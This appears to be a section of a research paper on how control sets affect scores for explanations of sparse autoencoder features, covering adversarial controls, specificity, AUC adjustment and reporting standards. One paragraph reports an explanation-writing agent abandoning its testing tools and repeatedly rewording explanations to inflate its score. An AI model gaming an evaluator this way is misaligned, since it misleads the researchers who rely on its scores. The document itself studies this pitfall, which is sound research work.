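In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets using 18 different models as the adversary. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the choice of adversary could change how the tested models ranked. The filter also tended to keep questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about. On two sets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model scored disproportionately badly.

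The same unfairness arises with explanations. Suppose the "stop" feature has two imperfect explanations, "the word *stop*" and "urging someone not to give up". A search for controls that defeat the first finds 50 excerpts about bus stops, on which the first has a specificity of 0 and the second has a specificity of 1. A search against the second finds 50 excerpts like "never give up on your dreams", and the scores are reversed. If the evaluator searches against only one explanation, the other scores higher. Scoring both on all 100 controls gives each a specificity of 0.50, which at least removes the advantage of not having been targeted. A system that writes separate tests for each explanation, like that of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, could do this with little extra work by testing every explanation on every text.

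Even then, the figure is 0.50 because the evaluator chose to collect 50 errors of each kind, although bus stops may be ten times as common as advice about dreams.

### Making the search informative

An evaluator who fixes the search budget in advance can report errors as a rate. For example, 100 errors among 100,000 random controls is an error rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.08% to 0.12%. Without a fixed budget, the evaluator can keep searching until the explanation fails, and almost every explanation eventually will. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers a statistical method that lets researchers stop at any point without raising the rate of false findings. The method tests whether a feature is causally necessary for a model's behavior, so it would need adapting to test an explanation.

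Counterexamples found in natural text and those written by a language model need separate scores, because only the natural ones come from a population that the evaluator can count. If a language model produces 30 counterexamples in 50 attempts, the 60% success rate depends on how good that model is at writing them, and it doesn't measure how common counterexamples are in any body of text. The rate is still useful for comparing explanations when the same language model gets the same number of attempts at each. Generated text may also be unlike anything the model under study normally processes, so the feature's activation on it may be a poor guide to what the feature does elsewhere.

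The evaluator should also give the selected controls to a second judge, since some of the errors may be the first judge's mistakes rather than faults in the explanation. If 40 of the 100 errors occur because the text fits the explanation and the other 60 are random mistakes, a careful second judge will repeat the 40 but almost none of the 60, so specificity on the same 100 controls will rise from 0 to about 0.60. A different kind of model makes a better second judge, because one from the same family as the first may repeat its random mistakes.

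Parkhamchuk and Payne show that a judge can score worse with a detailed explanation than with a simple one. Human experts described one feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 59% on detection with that explanation and 97.5% with Delphi's simpler one, "The phrase 'so far'". Across 27 features, the experts' explanations averaged 67.6% over three scoring methods, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's. The experts had tested their explanations on new prompts and covered the weaker activations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think the added qualifications confused the judge. The experts may also have been wrong about some of the features. Either way, searching for controls that this judge gets wrong with a detailed explanation would turn up many that a more capable judge would get right.

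An agent that used break testing to look for texts that falsify its explanation averaged 81.6%. It gradually stopped using its testing tools and began rewording explanations to raise the score, in one case 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%. An agent revises towards whatever the evaluator measures, so the final score must come from controls that weren't used to guide the revisions.

Rerunning the model on every selected control identifies the mislabelled ones so they can be removed, which takes little work for a few dozen. When the explanation uses a vague word such as "reasoning", someone other than the writer also has to check that the text fits the explanation.

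The remaining safeguard is to test the whole procedure on features whose correct explanation is known. An evaluator can write a short program that fires on "stop" after a negation, treat its output as the feature's activation, and search for counterexamples to the correct explanation. Any counterexample found is an error by the judge or the writer, and the number of them shows how many to expect when an explanation is exactly right. Repeating the search with a deliberately broad explanation of the same program shows whether it can find a known fault.

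Checks against known answers have already changed opinions about other SAE tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the measures in SAEBench, partly with artificial SAEs whose correct features are known, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead used random baselines, which should score poorly but scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando came close to a known-answer check when their system found two neurons whose function other researchers had already worked out by hand. But they list no accuracy for the system's explanations of those neurons, so the example is better evidence that it can find neurons than that it can test explanations.

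### Choosing the easiest controls too

An evaluator who can find the hardest controls can also find the easiest, by keeping those on which the judge is most confident that the feature doesn't fire. The scores on the two sets show how far the choice of controls could move the result. This range is useless if each set is tiny compared with the pool, because for nearly every explanation the hardest 50 of 100,000 controls give a specificity of 0 and the easiest 50 give 1.

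Fixing the share of the pool solves this. If the judge is wrong on a share $e$ of all controls, and the evaluator keeps the hardest share $s$, all the errors come first, so specificity is

$$1 - \frac{e}{s},$$

or 0 if $e$ is larger than $s$. The table applies this to three explanations.

| Controls kept | Judge wrong on 0.1% | Judge wrong on 1% | Judge wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
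| Hardest 1% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Easiest 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hardest 10% separates the three explanations much more clearly than the full pool does. Readers can see a weakness that a specificity of 0.95 hides, and can compare explanations at the same level of difficulty. The hardest 10% adds no information about how often the judge is wrong, since anyone who knows $e$ can calculate every row.

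Specificity on the easiest controls is not very informative, because it falls below 1 only if the judge accepts more than 90% of the pool. Balanced accuracy is more useful. Only missed activating examples can lower it on these controls, so no other choice of controls can give a higher score.

A score that varies widely across control sets suggests that the explanation covers too much. The broad explanation of the "stop" feature, for example, scores between 0.50 and 1 depending on the controls. A low maximum score suggests that the explanation covers too little, as with the narrow explanation of "stop", which scores 0.75 with every control set.

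## Comparing and reporting scores across control sets

Two scores can differ because of the explanations or because of the tests. Evaluators can easily rule out the tests as the cause when they compare two explanations of one feature, but this is much harder when they compare two SAEs or two models.

### When two scores are comparable

An evaluator can compare two explanations of the same feature by giving the same judge the same activating examples and controls with each explanation. The ranking may still depend on the kind of control, as it did with the broad and narrow explanations of "stop", but neither explanation is scored on an easier set of examples.

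Using the same features also makes small differences easier to detect, because a feature that is hard to explain lowers both scores. Suppose two explainers each describe 100 features, scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.12, and one explainer leads by 0.03 on average. If they described different features, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be about 0.033, so the lead could be chance. If they described the same features and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be about 0.015. (For two automated explainers, Parkhamchuk and Payne found a correlation of 0.81.)

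Different features can't be scored on exactly the same test, because text that is a control for one feature may activate another, and near controls have to resemble each feature's own activating examples. The same problem arises when comparing two SAEs, since their features don't correspond one to one. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared distributions of scores when they tested three SAE designs. On their smaller model, the largest gap was 0.44 standard deviations, between two designs scored by simulation, but the same two designs differed by 0.01 standard deviations on fuzzing.

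When they reworded the explanations but kept the test items, stable differences between features accounted for 82% of the variation in detection scores on the smaller model and 93% on the larger one. When they drew new activating examples, the shares were 18% and 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. A single feature's score in one paper is therefore hard to compare with a score in another, even if both papers used random controls.

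### Two methods and two control sets

Suppose two methods for writing explanations have these AUCs on the same features:

| | Random controls | Near controls | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.745 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| A's lead | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

If A's paper reports a score on random controls and B's paper reports one on the half-and-half mix, A appears to lead by 0.11. When both are scored on the mix, A leads by 0.025. The other 0.085 is how much A's own score would fall if near controls replaced half of its random ones. If the papers swapped control sets, B would appear to lead by 0.055, even though it scores lower than A on both kinds of control.

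A reader can't correct for this if B's paper reports only the 0.72. If B does at least as well as guessing on near controls, and no better on them than on random ones, its score on random controls could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.94. A's score is well inside that range.

### Standardising and matching

The simplest remedy is to report a score for each kind of control, as medical researchers do for subgroups of patients. Readers can then calculate the score for any mix of these controls.

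Epidemiologists use this idea to compare death rates between towns. They apply each town's death rate at every age to one standard population, so that a town with many old residents doesn't look unhealthy just because of their age. Evaluators can standardise explanation scores the same way, by averaging each method's scores across the kinds of control, using the same weights for every method. The last column of the table shows these averages with every kind of control weighted equally.

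Standardising can't make up for having very few controls of one kind. If a set has 90 random controls and 10 near ones, reweighting it to half and half gives an estimate about as precise as one from 36 controls split evenly between the two kinds. Evaluators should also choose the weights before they see the results, because a different mix can change the ranking. In the example the ranking stays the same, since A leads by between 0.02 and 0.03 for every mix of the two kinds.

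Another remedy is matching, where researchers choose controls that share some characteristic with the activating examples, such as source or language. Suppose 90% of a feature's activating examples are computer code, compared with 10% of its random controls, and the explanation is "computer code". A judge that applies it literally gets an AUC of 0.90. If the evaluator compares code only with code and prose only with prose, the AUC falls to 0.50, because the explanation identifies the feature's usual topic but not which code activates it.

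In 2008, the biostatisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe described how to adjust for such characteristics. If $v_j$ is the share of activating examples of kind $j$, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{jj}$ compares them with controls of the same kind, the covariate-adjusted AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{AUC}_{jj}.$$

This is the formula for pairs, but it leaves out comparisons between different kinds. Evaluators still need it when the controls are matched. In the earlier example with equal amounts of code and prose, the controls were matched by corpus. One explanation had an AUC of 1 within each corpus but only 0.75 when the evaluator pooled them, and its adjusted AUC is 1.

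Matching can also remove credit that an explanation deserves. If a feature responds to code in general, "computer code" is the right explanation, but the matched score hides that. The matched score should therefore be reported with the score on random controls, not in place of it.

When evaluators compare two SAEs, they could draw each feature's near controls from the 1% of non-activating excerpts that a single embedding model rates most similar to the activating examples. This is fairer than using decoder neighbours, but a feature for a rare topic may have little similar text, so its closest 1% will be easier to tell apart from the activating examples. Reporting the average similarity for each SAE would let readers check for this.

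### Harder text or a worse explanation?

In 2010, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg studied models that predict patients' risk of disease. They proposed a way to measure how much of the fall in a model's score on new patients occurs because those patients are harder to predict. As a benchmark, they calculated how well the model would perform on the new patients if its predicted risks were correct.

The same calculation works for a judge that states its confidence. Let $p_i$ be its confidence that excerpt $i$ activates the feature. If every confidence is accurate, the expected AUC is approximately

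$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{bench}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i$ is higher than $p_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The product $p_i(1-p_j)$ is the probability that excerpt $i$ activates the feature and excerpt $j$ doesn't.

Suppose the judge rates half of a large set of excerpts at 90% and half at 10%, which gives a benchmark of 0.90. On a second set, it rates half at 60% and half at 40%, which gives a benchmark of 0.60. Harder text alone would then lower the AUC from 0.90 to 0.60. If the AUC on the second set is 0.52, the further drop of 0.08 must have another cause, such as an explanation that is wrong about those excerpts.

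The benchmark can miss a serious fault if evaluators use it alone. For example, with the broad explanation, the judge might rate every excerpt that contains "stop" at 90%, although only one in ten of them activates the "stop" feature. The benchmark and the actual AUC would both be 0.50, because identical ratings can't be used to rank excerpts, so the text would seem to be at fault. The fault appears only when the evaluator also compares the judge's 90% confidence with the 10% of excerpts that activate the feature. This comparison requires excerpts in their natural proportions, or weights that restore those proportions.

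### Random baselines that match trained SAEs

The choice of controls matters for a dispute over whether interpretability scores show that an SAE has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same design.

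The scores of 0.90 and 0.88 are GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 50 activating examples and 50 random controls for each of 200 features. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If specificity was 0.97 for both SAEs, then sensitivity was 0.83 and 0.79, which accounts for the whole gap. The trained SAE's explanations could have been much better at excluding similar text without scoring any higher. Easy controls could therefore explain why the scores are so close, but this is untested because all the controls were random.

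Another explanation is that the researchers restricted only the baseline's decoder and trained its encoder freely. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the detection score depends on when it fires. Their baseline with a random, fixed encoder is a closer test of the detection score, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random controls were enough to reveal that difference.

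The scores also come from a single run. If they vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.12, the 0.02 gap has a margin of error of about 0.024, so the trained SAE's true lead could be zero or about 0.04.

Anyone who repeats the comparison with near controls should not choose them by decoder similarity. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here, a feature's closest neighbour would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. A baseline with random decoder directions would therefore be tested against "near" controls that aren't near, which would make its test easier than the trained SAE's.

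Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some with random weights, and scored 100 features per SAE. Fuzzing AUCs were often similar for trained and randomised models, especially among the larger models. The AUCs were near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input.

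Some individual scores suggest the test was too easy. One feature of a randomised model fires on "cou" in words such as "couple", but its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication". The explanation has a fuzzing AUC of 0.946. The judge is very unlikely to have reached that score by applying the explanation to "couple". It may have relied on the same letters being marked in several excerpts, or on some other difference in the marks. In items that Chen built with a recent version of Delphi, every control had a mark at the same position, and a rule based only on that position scored 0.978. Heap and colleagues also built on Delphi, but their version may not have had this flaw.

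Near controls might not separate the trained models from the randomised ones, and could even give the randomised models higher scores, reversing the expected order. Features of randomised models tend to fire on one token or a few, wherever they occur, so an explanation such as "the word 'vegetables'" may be accurate enough that near controls don't lower its score. Features in the later layers of trained models depend more on context, so near controls can lower their explanations' scores more.

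Comparisons between trained and randomised models would be fairer if they matched features by how widely their activations spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread and found that, in randomised versions of their largest model, features with a wide spread usually scored low, whereas some in the trained model scored high. Matching could therefore reveal an advantage of training that doesn't show in the overall average.

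### An agent, a one-pass explainer and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored 81.6%, close to the 83.8% for Delphi's one-pass explainer, and each had the best explanation for 13 of the 27 features. The human experts scored far lower. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit how high these scores can go.

The researchers scored all the explanations with Delphi, which has an optional setting for similar controls. If they left it off, easy controls could explain why the agent's explanations didn't score higher than Delphi's. The agent tested where its explanations stopped working, but random controls rarely include text near that boundary. Nobody has tested whether easy controls explain the result. The test would be cheap because all three explanations of a feature can share the same controls. At the price Paulo and colleagues give, having a judge read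 50 similar controls with each of the 81 explanations would cost about 25 cents.

Easy controls could hide an advantage for the experts' explanations, but they can't explain why the experts scored lower than Delphi on detection (58.0% against 85.1%). If the judge correctly rejected 97% of the controls, it recognised only 19% of the activating examples with the experts' explanations. The experts almost matched Delphi on embedding scoring, which needs no judge (85.9% against 87.5%). This supports Parkhamchuk and Payne's view that the judge had trouble applying the experts' explanations. The experts also described one feature by its effect on the model's next word, which doesn't help predict which text activates it.

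The ranking of the agent and Delphi depends on the mix of features too. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Agent | Delphi | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 83.1% | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 75.6% | 77.6% | 67.0% |
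| Under 10% | 5 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 59.5% |

The agent leads only in the first row. If that group made up more than about 60% of the sample instead of 19%, and the other groups kept the same proportions relative to each other, the agent would lead overall. Gaps of two points between groups of five features could easily be chance, so the agent may not be better on such features. But the figures show that a small lead is hard to interpret without knowing which features were in the sample.

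### Scoring without explanations

Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test doesn't use an explainer. People found the intruder among four activating examples 64% of the time on average. Language models' scores for the same features agreed well with people's, with a correlation of 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The intruder is still a control. Paulo and Belrose take it from text that activates other features, but almost any excerpt does, because 32 features fire on each token in their main SAEs. Most intruders will therefore be as easy to reject as random controls. Their second method, which measures whether activating examples are more similar to each other than to other text, also uses random controls.

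One of their experiments shows how much the choice of intruder affects accuracy. All five excerpts came from the same feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it activated that feature. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak activation hidden among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strong activation hidden among the weakest only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

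A version with near intruders would need carefully chosen markers. The test marks the firing tokens in the activating examples and random tokens in the intruder. If the activating examples all contain "don't stop" with "stop" marked, and the intruder is about a bus stop but has "the" marked, the markers reveal which example is the intruder. The evaluator would have to mark "stop" in the intruder too.

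### What a report should state

One tool medical researchers have for this is STARD, a checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. The 2015 version has 30 items, and an extension for AI-based tests followed in 2025. The items include how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had. For a feature explanation, these correspond to the strength of the activating examples and the kinds of control.

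QUADAS helps reviewers judge whether a study's results may be biased and whether they apply to the question at hand. The latest version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), changed the unit of assessment from the study to the individual estimate. This suits explanation scores, because the same paper may report one AUC on random controls and another on near controls, of which only the first is good evidence about ordinary text.

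Reviewers who use QUADAS-3 also describe an ideal study for each question before they assess the real studies, according to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool. An ideal study of whether a trained SAE's features are easier to explain than a baseline's would draw both sets of examples from one corpus, choose near controls by a rule based only on the text, and match the features on how often they fire and how widely their activation spreads.

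Scores also need a baseline. De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored each feature with another feature's description to see how well an irrelevant description does. They then scored the original descriptions again, once on new test items and once on the same items, which shows how much of a difference could come from the choice of items or from the judge. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score from a rule that doesn't use the explanation. The cues such a rule relies on don't always affect a comparison. Removing them did not change the one published gap between SAEs that Chen could rescore.

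The table below is an example of a complete report, with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | English web text in 32-token excerpts, from a sample of 10 million tokens |
| Labelling rule | Activating if the feature is above zero on any token, after rerunning the model on the exact excerpt |
| Features | 400, chosen at random from those that fire on at least 100 excerpts |
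| Activating examples | 50 per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range |
| Random controls | 100 per feature, from the same sample |
| Near controls | 50 per feature, chosen at random from the 1% of non-activating excerpts most similar to the activating examples, using a named embedding model |
| Judge | Named model and prompt, one excerpt at a time |
| Sensitivity | 0.78 |
| Specificity | 0.97 on random controls, 0.70 on near controls |
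| Balanced accuracy, with 95% interval across features | 0.875 (0.863 to 0.887) on random controls, 0.740 (0.725 to 0.755) on near controls |
| Floor | 0.51 on random controls with another feature's explanation |
| Precision at natural frequency | 12% for a feature that fires on 0.5% of excerpts |
| Missing results | Explainer refused 8 features; counting them as 0.50 lowers the score on random controls to 0.868 |

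The precision of 12% is calculated from the average sensitivity and the specificity on random controls, with 199 non-activating excerpts for every activating one. Using the specificity on near controls would give a figure that is much too low, because only 1% of non-activating text is that similar to activating text. The two specificities together also show that about nine in ten false positives are on less similar text. The judge wrongly accepts 3% of all non-activating text, and the most similar 1% contributes 0.3 percentage points of that. Making the explanations more specific about close cases would therefore do little for precision in ordinary text.

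The intervals have to reflect variation between features. On random controls, the judge gives nearly 60,000 answers, but the answers about one feature all depend on the same explanation. An interval that treats the answers as independent would be about four times too narrow and make small differences between explainers or SAEs seem much more certain than they are.
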